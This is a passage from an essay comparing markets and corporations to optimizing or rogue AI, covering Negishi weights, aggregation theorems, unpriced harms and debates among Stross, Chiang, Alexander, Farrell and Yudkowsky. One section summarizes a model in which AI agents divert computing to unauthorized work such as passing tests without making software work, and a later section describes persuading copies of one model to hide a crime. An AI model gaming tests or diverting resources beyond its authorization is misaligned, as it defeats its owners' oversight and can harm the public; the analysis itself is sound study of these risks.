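In 1954, Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu added an imaginary participant to their model of the economy to prove that some set of prices can balance supply and demand for every good at once. Debreu (1975), in *Four Aspects of the Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium*, calls it "the impersonal market". Consumers choose what to buy, firms choose what to make, and this participant chooses prices that maximize the total value of unmet demand. It has a goal, but it exists only in the proof. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, points out that the standard model leaves nobody to change prices, because every real buyer and seller takes them as given.

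Takashi Negishi found a more informative as-if goal. Negishi's *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (1960) contains a proof that a competitive equilibrium is also the solution to a problem that a central planner might face. Write *U*ᵢ for the utility of person *i*, a number that measures how well off that person is. The planner divides up the economy's resources so as to maximize

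*W* = α₁*U*₁ + α₂*U*₂ + … + αₙ*U*ₙ,

where the weight αᵢ says how much person *i* counts. Negishi showed that the market's outcome maximizes *W* if each weight is the inverse of that person's marginal utility of income, which is the extra utility that one more dollar would bring them.

The reason is quite simple. Call the marginal utility of income λᵢ. A sensible shopper goes on buying a good until one more unit is worth exactly what it costs, so for every good they buy

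extra utility from one more unit = λᵢ × price.

The planner should move goods between people until one more unit would add the same amount to *W* whoever received it, so that

αᵢ × extra utility from one more unit = the same number for everyone.

If αᵢ = 1/λᵢ, the left-hand side of the second equation becomes the price, which is indeed the same for everyone. People have therefore solved the planner's problem by shopping, although nobody stated it.

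The proof assumes that everyone takes prices as given, that extra consumption never becomes more valuable as a person consumes more, and that firms don't get more efficient as they grow. It also assumes that each person's utility depends only on what that person consumes, which is false when there is pollution.

### One dollar, one vote

Suppose that Anna owns 50 kg of rice and 20 kg of beans, and Ben owns 5 kg of beans. They have the same tastes:

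*U* = ½ log(rice) + ½ log(beans).

Anyone with this utility function spends half of their wealth on each food. If rice costs $1 a kilo and beans cost $2, Anna's stock is worth $90 and Ben's is worth $10. Together they want to spend $50 on rice and $50 on beans, which buys exactly the 50 kg of rice and 25 kg of beans that exist, so these prices are an equilibrium. (Two people could haggle, of course. Imagine a town with thousands of Annas and as many Bens, so that nobody can influence the price.)

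| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | $90 | $10 |
| Rice eaten | 45 kg | 5 kg |
| Beans eaten | 22.5 kg | 2.5 kg |
| Utility of one more dollar | 1/90 | 1/10 |
| Weight | 90 | 10 |

With logarithmic tastes, an extra dollar is worth one divided by the number of dollars a person has, so the weights are 90 and 10. A planner who maximized 90*U*(Anna) + 10*U*(Ben) would give Anna nine tenths of each food, as the market does, while a planner who weighted them equally would give each half.

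Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, derive the same pattern for people with logarithmic tastes and call it "one dollar one vote". Their complaint is that the market starts from whatever distribution of property already exists. They don't blame trade for the inequality, since Anna was already rich when the market opened and trade left both traders better off.

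A dollar does Ben nine times as much good as it does Anna, but he has one ninth of her weight in *W*, so *W* is the same whoever gets it. In the economist Brad DeLong's *A Non-Sokratic Dialogue on Social Welfare Functions* (Equitable Growth, 2003), a character says that the market's allocation can be justified only by assuming that moving wealth from one person to another never does society any good.

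The as-if goal has practical consequences because some economists have turned it into a real one. Climate-economics models are often used to find the policy that maximizes global welfare. If everyone counted equally, that policy would equalize incomes between rich and poor regions before dealing with the climate. According to Stanton (2010), modellers prevent this with Negishi weights, which freeze the existing distribution of income, and few of the people who use the models know about it. She argues that the resulting advice would be best only in a world where redistribution is impossible. In Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, DeLong replies that it wouldn't be best even there. Suppose a policy gains Anna $2 and costs Ben $1, and nobody can make Anna compensate him. If an extra dollar adds 1/90 to Anna's welfare and 1/10 to Ben's, then with Negishi weights of 90 and 10 the policy scores 2 −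 1 = 1 and passes. With equal weights it scores 2/90 − 1/10, or about −0.08, and fails. DeLong seems to be right, since Ben's loss hurts him just as much whether or not a transfer is possible.

### A goal that changes with the owners

Now suppose the government takes $40 worth of food from Anna and gives it to Ben. Each now has $50 and a weight of 50, so the market's outcome maximizes the equally weighted sum of their utilities. This outcome is much worse by the old weights, so an agent trying to maximize 90*U*(Anna) + 10*U*(Ben) would have resisted the transfer, just as a paperclip maximizer would resist being made to care about staples. Anna may well resist it too, but traders will adjust to the new distribution as readily as they did to the old one.

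The weights can change even if nobody redistributes anything. If rice comes into fashion and Anna and Ben both start spending 60 per cent of their wealth on it, the price of rice rises to $1.20 and the price of beans falls to $1.60. Ben's 5 kg of beans are now worth $8 and Anna's stock is worth $92. Ben's weight has fallen because people want beans less. If nobody wanted what he had to sell, his weight would fall to zero. Alexander fears this will happen to coffee workers once robots can pick coffee more cheaply.

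Negishi's proof shows that the weights are little like a goal that guides anything. He starts with arbitrary weights, finds the planner's best allocation and the prices that go with it, and checks whether people could afford what the planner gives them. With equal weights, Ben would receive $50 worth of food but have only $10 to pay for it, so his weight has to come down. Negishi proved that some set of weights needs no further correction. So in general one has to find the equilibrium to learn what it maximizes, which makes the as-if goal a poor tool for prediction.

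Some markets are exceptions. Garg, Tao and Végh (2024) discuss a broad class of tastes for which the market outcome maximizes a weighted geometric mean of people's utilities. If people's budgets are also fixed in advance, an economist can write down this mean first and use it to predict the prices. The as-if goal is then as useful as Φ was for the drivers.

So Hayek and Negishi can both be right. Nobody in the market ranks all the ends that people use it for, and no ranking continues to apply when property changes hands. Under Negishi's assumptions, each equilibrium still maximizes a weighted sum of people's utilities.

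### Why a crowd need not behave like one person

Economists had long studied when one person's purchases can be explained as maximizing a stable utility function. *What a Difference a Sum (∑) Makes* (2012) recounts how Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu took up the same question for a whole market in the early 1970s. Their discouraging results are known as the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem.

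The theorem concerns excess demand, the amount of each good that people want at given prices minus the amount there is. Kirman lists three properties that carry over from individuals to the total. Excess demand changes without jumps as prices change. Its total value at any prices is zero, because people can spend only what they have. Doubling every price leaves it unchanged. Debreu proved that these are the only ones. For any pattern of excess demand with these three properties, some collection of perfectly rational people would together produce it at all prices above a floor, which can be as low as one likes. Sonnenschein (1972), in *Market Excess Demand Functions*, had already shown that the demand for a single good could follow any polynomial curve over some range of prices.

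This means that a group of rational people can choose *x* when it could have had *y*, and later choose *y* when it could have had *x*, which no single person with stable preferences would do. It also means that the same people with the same property may have several equilibria, each with its own prices and therefore its own Negishi weights, so knowing that the market will maximize a weighted sum doesn't tell us which sum.

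The economy may not even settle into an equilibrium. In 1960 Herbert Scarf described three people and three goods. Each person owns one good and wants to consume it with an equal amount of one other good, like left and right shoes. This economy has exactly one equilibrium, but if prices rise for goods in short supply and fall for goods in surplus, they circle around it forever. Christopher Anderson, Charles Plott and colleagues tested this in a laboratory with human traders in 2004, and average prices circled the equilibrium in the direction that Scarf's model predicts. An economy like this isn't an optimizer in Flint's sense, since it doesn't converge on anything. By contrast, when Vernon Smith had students trade a single imaginary good in the 1950s, prices usually got close to the equilibrium within a few rounds. The laboratory evidence therefore supports a tendency towards equilibrium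 in a single market, but doesn't guarantee that all markets together will reach one.

Kirman criticized a shortcut that macroeconomists used to avoid the problem. They treated all the consumers in a country as one "representative individual" who maximizes utility, which guarantees a single stable equilibrium. He thought the representative individual deserved "a decent burial". Even if one imaginary person would buy exactly what the whole population buys, a new policy may affect people differently, and the imaginary person's choices may then no longer match theirs. Michael Jerison's example shows a worse problem. The representative makes the same choices as two people combined, yet prefers situation *a* to situation *b* when both of them prefer *b*. An adviser who took the representative's preferences to be those of "the economy" would therefore recommend a change from *b* to *a* that both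 people opposed.

Making people more alike doesn't help much. Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch proved in 1986 that the theorem still holds when everyone has identical tastes and almost identical incomes. Jackson and Yariv find in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* that a representative who inherits the structure of the population's preferences exists only under very strong restrictions on what people are like. Variety is more promising. Werner Hildenbrand showed in 1983 that if each higher income bracket contains a smaller share of people than the one below it, demand becomes orderly and the equilibrium is unique and stable, even if some individuals behave oddly. Real incomes don't follow that pattern exactly, but the result suggests that where markets are predictable, it may be because people's quirks cancel out, which doesn't require anything like a single mind.

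### Harms that have no price

All of this concerns markets in which people pay for everything that affects them. Suppose instead that several competing brickworks stand next to a town. One builder would pay $99 for a load of bricks, the next $98, and so on. Competition keeps the price at the $20 it costs to make a load, so the builders buy 80 loads. Smoke from each load does $30 of damage to the neighbours' health and washing, and nobody pays for it.

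| Loads | Gain to builders and brickmakers | Damage from smoke | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | $3,160 | $2,400 | $760 |
| 50 | $2,725 | $1,500 | $1,225 |

The market outcome maximizes the first of these sums and takes no account of the second. It no longer maximizes any positively weighted sum of everybody's utility. The builder who buys the 79th load gains $1 from it, while the neighbours lose $30. If they paid him $10 not to buy it, everyone would be better off, and every such sum would rise. Three neighbours might arrange this, but ten thousand would probably be as stuck as the fish farmers.

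The market most resembles Bostrom's machine here, because what it maximizes doesn't include the harm to the neighbours' lungs. But that harm is left out because no one is charged for it. A charge of $30 a load would cut sales to 50 loads.

### Misaligned AI agents in a competitive market

Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, has combined an unpriced harm with agents that really do hold goals. In the model in Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, every firm hands a fixed amount of computing capacity *A* to an AI agent. The agent puts *a* of it into useful work and diverts *b* to something its owner never authorized, such as passing tests of its software without making the software work. It chooses *b* to maximize

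*m* × profit + ψ log(1 + *b*/*b*₀).

The second term is the agent's reward for the unauthorized task, *b*₀ sets how quickly that reward tails off, and ψ measures how misaligned the agent is. The owner knows all this but can't control how the agent uses the capacity.

Greater total diversion by the agents also raises the chance that a common disaster destroys part of what the economy has produced. The letter *m* stands for the share of profit that firms can expect to keep given this risk.

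Prices restrain the agents. If all the agents start to divert more computing, firms have less useful computing to combine with human labour, so they want fewer workers, and wages fall until everybody has a job again. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful computing more profitable, so an agent that cares at all about profit gives up more by diverting the next unit. Pinter calls this price discipline, though nobody imposes it deliberately. In his main example, halving the useful computing would raise the profit from the next unit by about 59 per cent if wages stayed the same, because useful computing would be scarcer. The fall in wages brings the increase to about 74 per cent.

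The restraint weakens because a disaster reduces profit but not the agent's other reward. Software that passed its test has still passed, even if a disaster later cuts the firm's income. As the agents divert more, *m* falls, which makes useful work less rewarding by comparison and gives them a reason to divert even more.

There can be several equilibria because the probability of disaster depends on what the agents do; if it were fixed, there would be only one. Pinter's example, in which a disaster destroys 99 per cent of output, has three.

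| Share of computing diverted | Chance of disaster | Share of profit firms expect to keep |
|---|---|---|
| about 3% | about 14% | about 86% |
| about 35% | about 83% | about 18% |
| about 87% | about 99% | about 2% |

The agents have the same goals in every row. If each expects the others to behave, profit looks safe and useful work is worth doing. But when they expect one another to divert nearly everything, profit is practically lost, and each agent may as well do the same. The middle equilibrium is fragile because a small error in the agents' expectations leads them towards one of the other equilibria. The agents don't communicate and none of them wants a disaster, though an investigator who saw only the last row might suspect a conspiracy.

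Small changes in the agents' goals can also have large effects. In the same example, zero diversion is an equilibrium when ψ is at most 0.020, so agents can be misaligned and still do only useful work. As ψ rises further, diversion stays low at first, but past about 0.027 the low equilibrium disappears and only the one with very high diversion is left. Someone watching the agents would have little warning of this change.

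The market also produces the wrong amount of computing capacity. Investors allow for the risk of a disaster when they decide how much to build, but each ignores his own contribution to that risk because he is too small to affect it. In one of Pinter's examples, they install 1 unit of capacity when about 0.86 would be best for people. The obvious remedy is a charge on capacity, but with two industries this can lower welfare. Suppose one industry makes software and the other makes devices that need it. If device makers get more computing, they make more devices, so software becomes relatively scarce. Its price then rises, and the agents in software firms go back to useful work. In Pinter's numerical example, a small charge on the industry with heavy diversion raises welfare, while a charge on the other lowers it.

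Pinter also considers a single controller that directs the agents of many firms. This controller is large enough to take into account two effects of its own diversion. Diversion pushes down its clients' wage bills, which makes diverting more attractive, but it also makes a disaster more likely, which makes diverting less attractive. Putting more firms under one controller can therefore increase or reduce diversion, depending on which effect is bigger.

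Nobody knows which row of the table describes the real economy. To get a rough idea, Pinter asked four language models, three times each, for plausible values of the main quantities. In all twelve sets of central estimates, the loss in a disaster was 10 to 20 per cent of income. Each set gave a single equilibrium, with 1 to 7 per cent of capacity diverted and a 0.1 to 1.3 per cent chance of disaster. This is weak evidence, because the low diversion was itself one of the models' guesses, and two of the 36 scenarios they suggested implied chances of disaster of about 68 and 83 per cent. Pinter proposes instead to measure how much capacity AI agents actually divert and how they respond when prices and reward rules change.

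## What is the comparison of corporations with rogue AI meant to show?

In Pinter's model, companies pursue profit and the AI agents inside them cause the trouble. Other writers say that the company itself is the rogue AI, made of people instead of chips. They mostly agree on the similarity but draw very different conclusions from it, some of which contradict one another.

### Machines made of people

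The idea is much older than computers. Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) by asking why we shouldn't say that a watch, which moves itself by springs and wheels, has an artificial life. He then called the state "an Artificiall Man", stronger than a natural man and intended to protect him, with the sovereign as its soul and civil war as its death. In a later chapter, he wrote that too many corporations inside a state are like worms in a man's entrails.

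Hobbes reasoned that people can build machines that move themselves, and that a state is such a machine, made of people. Because it coordinates their movements, it can do what none of them could do alone, such as stop them killing one another. It had to work even with a fool in charge. In *The Handover*, the Cambridge professor of politics David Runciman (2023) notes that Hobbes never credits the state with an intelligence of its own, and that he thought groups tended to be stupider than their members.

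Norbert Wiener was the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he retells a story in which a father uses a magic monkey's paw to wish for a hundred pounds. The father gets the money from his son's employer, as consolation for the son's death at the factory. Wiener thought that a decision-making machine that couldn't learn would carry out requests just as literally, and that one that could learn would not be bound to decide as we would. He added that an organization that uses people as "cogs and levers and rods" is also a machine. Handing a decision to an army or a corporation can therefore be as dangerous as handing it to a computer.

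Wiener's conclusion depends on a condition that later writers tend to drop. An organization is a machine in his sense when it doesn't use its members as responsible human beings, so a company is less of a machine if its engineers can refuse to ship a dangerous product. He also blamed people rather than machines. A Dominican friar called Dubarle had imagined a computer that would govern whole populations. Wiener thought it far too crude to seize power, and was more afraid of rulers who might use it, or who might govern just as mechanically without it.

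Runciman makes a historical argument. He describes modern states and corporations as artificial agents that can act in their own right on a scale no person could manage. Unlike ancient Rome, they follow a blueprint that works in places as different as Denmark and South Korea, so they have spread almost like manufactured goods. In about two centuries they helped to more than double life expectancy, but also brought global wars and colonial exploitation. Runciman calls this change the First Singularity, borrowing futurists' name for the moment when AI transforms human life. He adds that states and corporations made AI possible and will still dominate the world it enters. He concludes that our future depends on how states, corporations and AIs deal with one another, and that people will have to pick sides.

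According to Blake Smith, who reviewed Runciman's book in *Literary Review*, Runciman thinks that states and corporations will be our best means of restraining AI. A reviewer in the *New Statesman* objects that the state was never as independent as this suggests, because it served a particular class by forcing markets open and securing cheap labour. If that is right, whether we can rely on the state to restrain AI depends on who controls the state.

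### What company history can predict

In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig, the science fiction writer Charles Stross (2017) called corporations "very old, very slow AI's". He dated the arrival of artificial intelligence to no later than 1844, when Britain began to let anyone register a company for a fee, without a royal charter or an act of Parliament. A company is a legal person that can replace its workers, and even its chief executive, and carry on. It has a declared goal, such as brewing beer, but it also needs revenue to survive, and Stross compared this need to the goal of a paperclip maximizer.

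A company usually earns revenue by pursuing its declared goal, but it can also change its surroundings so that the money comes in anyway. Cars, for example, sell better where there are fuel pipelines, spread-out suburbs and laws against jaywalking, so car makers lobbied for favourable laws. Stross counts about one and a quarter million road deaths a year as a side effect of selling cars. Governments made cars safer by requiring seat belts and crumple zones, but he thinks regulators fail in two ways. They often have to recruit experts from the industry they regulate, and those experts may go on serving their old colleagues. They are also slow. By the time the European Court of Justice ruled that Uber was a taxi service, the company was eight years old and had spread around the world.

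From this Stross predicts what AI will do. Companies seek revenue and reshape their surroundings to get it, the law restrains them late and badly, and companies are building the new AI. He therefore expects AI to serve its owners' revenue and to change too fast for the law to keep up. Social networks sell attention to advertisers, so their software learns to show people whatever holds their attention, including things that frighten or enrage them. Political campaigns can then use the same tools to aim propaganda at individual voters. (He cited Cambridge Analytica, which profiled voters from Facebook data, as proof that this already worked. The evidence that it changed many votes is thin.)

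The forecast was reasonable, but it depends very little on the likeness between companies and AI. It depends mainly on the fact that companies own the software. Someone who thought a company was nothing like an AI could still predict that an advertising business would train its software to hold people's attention. The likeness would matter more for predicting what an AI might do against its owner's wishes, which Stross doesn't attempt. In 2017 he saw little evidence that self-directed, human-like AI was coming soon.

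Some readers took the talk as reassuring. O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2018) summarized it as "don't worry about AI", although Stross had said that the problem was urgent and that new kinds of AI would warp society even more than companies had. Boing Boing (2017) reported that he thought technology tycoons were projecting their fears of their own businesses onto computers. This reading has more support, since Stross called Elon Musk's alarm about AI "curiously mirror blind".

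A commenter on the forum MetaFilter, in *Dude you broke the future* (2018), objected that a company responds to feedback from customers and rivals, while a paperclip maximizer has a goal that ignores the outside world. This is half right. A competent paperclip maximizer would pay close attention to feedback to find out what was getting in its way, but it would use what it learned only to choose better means to the same goal. Pressure on a company can also change its goals, because new owners or managers may want something else. Stross himself says that existing companies have several aims at once, including whatever the person currently in charge happens to want.

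### Is fear of AI really fear of capitalism?

Nine days before Stross's talk, BuzzFeed published *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, an essay by another science fiction writer, Ted Chiang. The essay starts from Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. The machine grows exponentially and destroys its competitors without considering whether it should. Chiang says that every technology startup would like to do the same, and that some of the people who warn about the machine made their fortunes that way. He concludes that they have unconsciously created "a devil in their own image".

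Chiang also says that companies and the machine both lack insight, the term psychologists use for a person's recognition of their own condition. Managers are presumably capable of it, but he thinks capitalism trains them to replace their own judgement of what is good with whatever the market decides. He wants companies to recover some insight, and says that governments have to regulate them because they have so little.

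In his reply, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, Alexander accepts that corporations resemble rogue AI and tries to explain why. Everyone who works at Facebook knows that people value friendships away from the screen, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. A superintelligence might also know what people value and have no incentive to act on it. But he thinks it very odd to use the resemblance as evidence that AI is safe. He compares this to arguing that engineers will never build a fusion power plant because stars are the real fusion plants, when the two would be alike only because the same process would drive both.

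Alexander also distrusts the diagnosis of projection. As a psychiatrist, he has seen amateur therapists tell a patient who thinks her husband hates their children that she must secretly hate them herself, and then be astonished when the husband turns out to be abusing them. He also traces the theory of AI risk to Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and to Yudkowsky, rather than to technology tycoons.

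I find the reply convincing within its limits. If every worried billionaire is projecting, that may explain their worry, but it doesn't show whether the danger exists. Chiang's premises could even support the fear. He finds it ironic that people hope to give a superintelligence human goals when society never managed to align Facebook or Amazon with the public good. Someone else might take that failure as a sign that aligning a much more capable system will be very hard.

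Several of Alexander's readers replied that he had missed the point because Chiang was writing about capitalism, not AI. One took the essay to be claiming that capitalism is dangerous for the kinds of reasons that billionaires think AI is dangerous. That claim could be true whether or not AI is dangerous, and the example of the stars doesn't affect it. Most of the essay fits this reading. Chiang complains that Uber steered people with bad credit into car loans and took the repayments out of their earnings, and that hardly anyone can run a business online without Google.

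But this reading doesn't fit everything Chiang wrote. He says that the fears are probably sincere but that this "doesn't mean they reflect a real threat", and that we don't need to worry about Google's DeepMind. He also gives reasons unrelated to projection. He says the methods that made AlphaGo Zero the best Go player in the world are no use for cooking scrambled eggs in somebody's kitchen. He also says superintelligence is such a vague idea that one could just as well picture a kindly genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time on theorems. A commenter replied that if a superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, it would be strange to assume that most of them are safe to live with. Bostrom's argument makes the mathematician less reassuring too, because more computing power would help it prove theorems just as it would help another AI make paperclips.

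Chiang later addressed the question directly in a *New Yorker* essay, which University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* summarizes. He argued that an "intelligence explosion", in which programs keep designing better versions of themselves, becomes less plausible the more closely one examines its assumptions. He told Perrigo, of *Time* magazine, that a self-improving computer was an interesting idea for a story but that it was jarring to hear people talk as if it would happen. This is the right kind of argument to have, because it is about what AI can do and not about who is afraid of it. But it is now partly out of date. Although the explosion is still a forecast, AI companies now use their models for much of the work of building the next ones.

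### Language models as institutions

Stross compares companies with AI to make companies seem more like agents, while the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi use much the same comparison to make language models seem less like agents. *Behold the AI shoggoth* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2023) begins with a popular internet joke that pictures a language model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from a novel by H. P. Lovecraft, behind a friendly mask. In his blog post *On Shoggothim* (2023), Shalizi agrees that the models are monsters but calls them minor and recent members of an old family. Like the models, the older members, which include the market, simplify what is in human minds and put it to new uses.

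*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, starts from Hayek's point that a price sums up more about an economy than anyone could know. Election results do something similar for opinions, and official statistics for populations. These summaries are "lossy", meaning that they leave out details that nobody can recover from them. A language model makes a lossy summary of an enormous body of writing. On this view, someone who asks it for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

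Markets and elections don't perceive the world or invent goals, although the people who take part in them do. The *Science* paper concludes that large models don't either, and that the history of print, markets and bureaucracies is a better guide to the models' effects than stories about superintelligence. For example, before the financial crisis of 2008, central banks relied on a few key statistics and paid little attention to the housing market, so one might ask what a language model leaves out and who will be hurt by the omission. The history also suggests remedies, since people responded to the dangers of print with editors and libel laws, and to bank failures with deposit insurance.

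Farrell and colleagues also explain why people personify such systems. People find it hard to think about very large systems but are used to learning from stories, which have characters. The paper calls chatbots the successors of characters like Hercules and Peter Rabbit.

The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, calls markets, bureaucracies and democracies "slow-AI" systems. The phrase is nearly Stross's, but DeLong's view is closer to Farrell and Shalizi's, because he means that these institutions process information and coordinate millions of people. "Slow AI" can therefore mean either a ruthless agent or a sort of calculating device, depending on the writer.

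The *Science* paper is persuasive about what a model gets from its training text, but less so about what companies have since built with models. A fairly simple program can give a model a task, let it run commands on a computer, show it the results and ask what to do next. Together, the program and the model often find another way when the first one fails, which is good evidence that they hold a goal. Farrell and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI systems were still very far from the human ability to act on a changing world and revise their picture of it. By late 2026 that was no longer true of work done on a computer. In any case, something can be both an institution and an agent. A tax office, for example, reduces people's lives to a few categories and also sends inspectors to find the ones who haven't paid.

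### Speed, copying and quality of thought

The strength of each of these arguments depends on how similar companies and AI are. The most careful comparison is *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article Yudkowsky wrote for Arbital, a website he helped found. It compares companies with a hypothetical superintelligence, and the AI systems of 2026 fall somewhere between the two.

A company has no basic advantage in speed over the people in it. It can have a thousand lawyers read a thousand contracts in a morning, but if each step in a piece of reasoning depends on the one before, a thousand lawyers will take about as long as one. An AI can do those steps faster than a person. This advantage has grown as AI agents have learned to do longer pieces of work without stopping for help. They still have to wait for deliveries, clinical trials and courts, so the advantage is greatest in work such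 as programming, where a computer can check each step immediately.

With the blueprint that Runciman describes, anybody can register a new company in an afternoon, but the new company doesn't come with experienced engineers. An AI developer can run a trained model on more machines, and each copy has all the skills of the original. Yudkowsky expected a paperclip maximizer to use perfectly cooperative copies of itself. Developers in 2026 do run large teams of copies, which they didn't when he wrote, but copies with different instructions and information can still work against each other.

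On quality of thought, Yudkowsky argues that a company the size of Microsoft would have lost to the world champion at Go in 2010. It could have picked its best player, but adding thousands of weaker ones wouldn't have made that player much better. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves. Companies do much better when they can divide up a task. No single engineer at Boeing could design an airliner as good as the company's. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, says this is why companies come closest to what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, though he reserves the term for systems far more powerful than any existing group.

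AlphaGo Zero, which Chiang found unthreatening, became better at Go than any human, something Yudkowsky's imaginary Microsoft couldn't do. It learned by playing against itself. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that no mathematician had been able to solve. They still make mistakes that no competent employee would make, so they aren't better thinkers in every respect. But the likeness between corporations and AI has weakened most in quality of thought. Yudkowsky observes that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee, and they can't do much about it because they can't redesign their employees' brains. AI developers, by contrast, change how their models think with every new version.

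Yudkowsky also pointed out that a company operates among governments, trading partners and rivals of similar ability, while a superintelligence might pull so far ahead that it could ignore everyone else. No AI system has done that yet, and in 2026 several companies sell models of roughly equal ability. In this respect, AI systems resemble companies more than he expected.

### Firms with hardly any staff

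A company also depends on people who have lives outside it. Yudkowsky notes that even tobacco companies consist entirely of humans, who might object to being turned into paperclips. Staff can refuse an order or warn the public, as Frances Haugen did in 2021 when she gave journalists thousands of Facebook's internal documents. But tobacco companies had no trouble finding people to sell cigarettes. Staff are most likely to restrain a company when the harm would reach or shock them, and much less likely when it is slow and falls on strangers.

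AI agents weaken this restraint when they take over the work. Stross said in 2017 that companies were keeping each worker only while that worker was more efficient than software. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people filled the fridge. Claude lost money in the first month, partly by selling metal cubes for less than they cost, but later versions did better. A company that replaced most of its staff with AI agents could work at an AI's speed and copy its workforce at will. That would make it much more like a rogue AI than any company Stross had in mind.

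AI workers can refuse orders too, and developers train them to refuse some harmful requests. But copies of one model tend to make the same judgements. A manager who wants to hide a crime from a hundred employees has to worry about the most honest of them. If the employees are a hundred copies of one model, wording that persuades one copy will probably persuade most of the others.

The law also restrains companies mainly through people. Yudkowsky imagines a company that has a rival's chief executive murdered. Whoever arranged it would risk prison while much of the profit went to others, so hardly any manager would try it, even if the company would profit. An AI agent can't go to prison, and it loses nothing when the company is fined. For now, there is usually still a person a court can hold responsible. In Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are registered, every director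 must be human. But a director who approves the work of thousands of agents may have no idea what they did.

A company might even be able to do without the director. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that existing American law lets someone set up a limited liability company, write an agreement that puts software in charge of it and then resign as its last member. Other lawyers doubt that a court would let such a company survive.

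## Does a corporation have a goal of its own?

Stross and Chiang both assumed that a company pursues something, whether revenue or growth. Many economists would reply that only the people in a company pursue anything, while some philosophers think a well-organized company can have aims that none of its people share. Whether a company's goal, real or apparent, is profit is a separate question.

### A web of contracts

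The best-known attack on personifying companies is by the economists Jensen and Meckling. *Theory of the Firm* (1976) calls it "seriously misleading" to ask what a firm's objective should be or whether it has a social responsibility. Jensen and Meckling describe a firm as a legal fiction at the centre of a web of contracts with workers, suppliers, lenders, shareholders and customers. These people want different things, and the firm's behaviour is the outcome of their bargaining. Jensen and Meckling say the behaviour of a market arises in the same way, yet we seldom think of the wheat market as an individual.

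Jensen and Meckling focus on the bargain between a company's owners and its manager. Suppose a founder owns all of her company and would like a $1,000 painting for the office. She pays the full price, so she buys it only if it is worth that much to her. If she sells 90 per cent of the shares and stays on as manager, the painting costs her only $100, because the other shareholders pay the rest. Investors expect this and offer less for the shares, which gives her a reason to let them monitor her. Jensen and Meckling define agency costs as the sum of what the shareholders spend on monitoring, what the manager spends on reassuring them, and the loss that remains because she still buys some paintings.

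A firm with a hired manager will therefore usually be worth less than it could be. David Gindis, in *On the Origins, Meaning and Influence of Jensen and Meckling's Definition*, reports that Jensen and Meckling reached this view almost by accident. A colleague had asked them for a provocative lecture on the theme that the business of business is profit. Jensen recalled that as they worked on it, they found it harder and harder to claim that firms actually maximize profit. Gindis adds that their definition was also a reply to the activists of the 1970s, who, Jensen and Meckling thought, imagined that imposing costs on corporations would not hurt any individuals. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025) gives the same idea as the motive for Jensen's work in general, namely that people in an organization have different interests and the resulting conflicts cost money.

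On this account, evidence about a firm's goal is evidence about somebody's incentives. If the company buys fewer paintings after the manager's stake goes up, and its mission statement hasn't changed, then her incentives explain the drop, not the mission statement. But the comparison with the wheat market goes too far. A company whose main product fails has a board, a budget and people whose job is to find another product, whereas nobody decides how the wheat market will respond when the price collapses.

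### Judgments that no member holds

The philosopher Peter French built a theory on that difference in a 1979 article, "The Corporation as a Moral Person". According to French, a company has a decision structure consisting of a chart of who answers to whom and rules for recognizing when a decision is the company's. He imagined three executives of Gulf Oil voting on whether to join a uranium cartel. One might vote yes to please the chairman and another because he dislikes a rival. If the vote follows the company's procedure and fits its established policy, French says, Gulf Oil joined the cartel for Gulf Oil's reasons, whatever the three men privately wanted.

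That could be just a manner of speaking. Christian List and Philip Pettit make a stronger argument in their book *Group Agency* (2011). It starts from a puzzle about voting. In one of Pettit's examples, retold in Futility Closet's *The Discursive Dilemma* (2016), three employees vote on whether to give up some pay for a safety measure. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

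| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tom | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Uma | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Rosa, Tom and Uma each hold consistent views. All three reject the sacrifice, yet a majority accepts each of the three reasons for it. The group will reject the sacrifice if it votes on the conclusion alone, but if it votes on the reasons and lets the answer follow, it will approve the sacrifice even though every member opposes it.

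List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem extends beyond majority rule. A procedure might settle each question using only the members' views on that question, treat every question the same way, and count all members equally. When the questions are logically connected, no such procedure gives complete and consistent answers for every possible combination of members' opinions. To stay consistent, a group must sometimes let its earlier commitments overrule its members' present opinions. List and Pettit count a group as an agent if it reliably forms judgments and goals in some such way and acts on them.

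Board minutes might contain evidence that a corporation has a goal of its own. Suppose they record that a company turned down a profitable contract because of a policy it had adopted ten years earlier, although all the current directors would have liked to sign. If those directors then retire and their successors also keep to the policy, it becomes hard to find anyone whose wishes explain the refusal.

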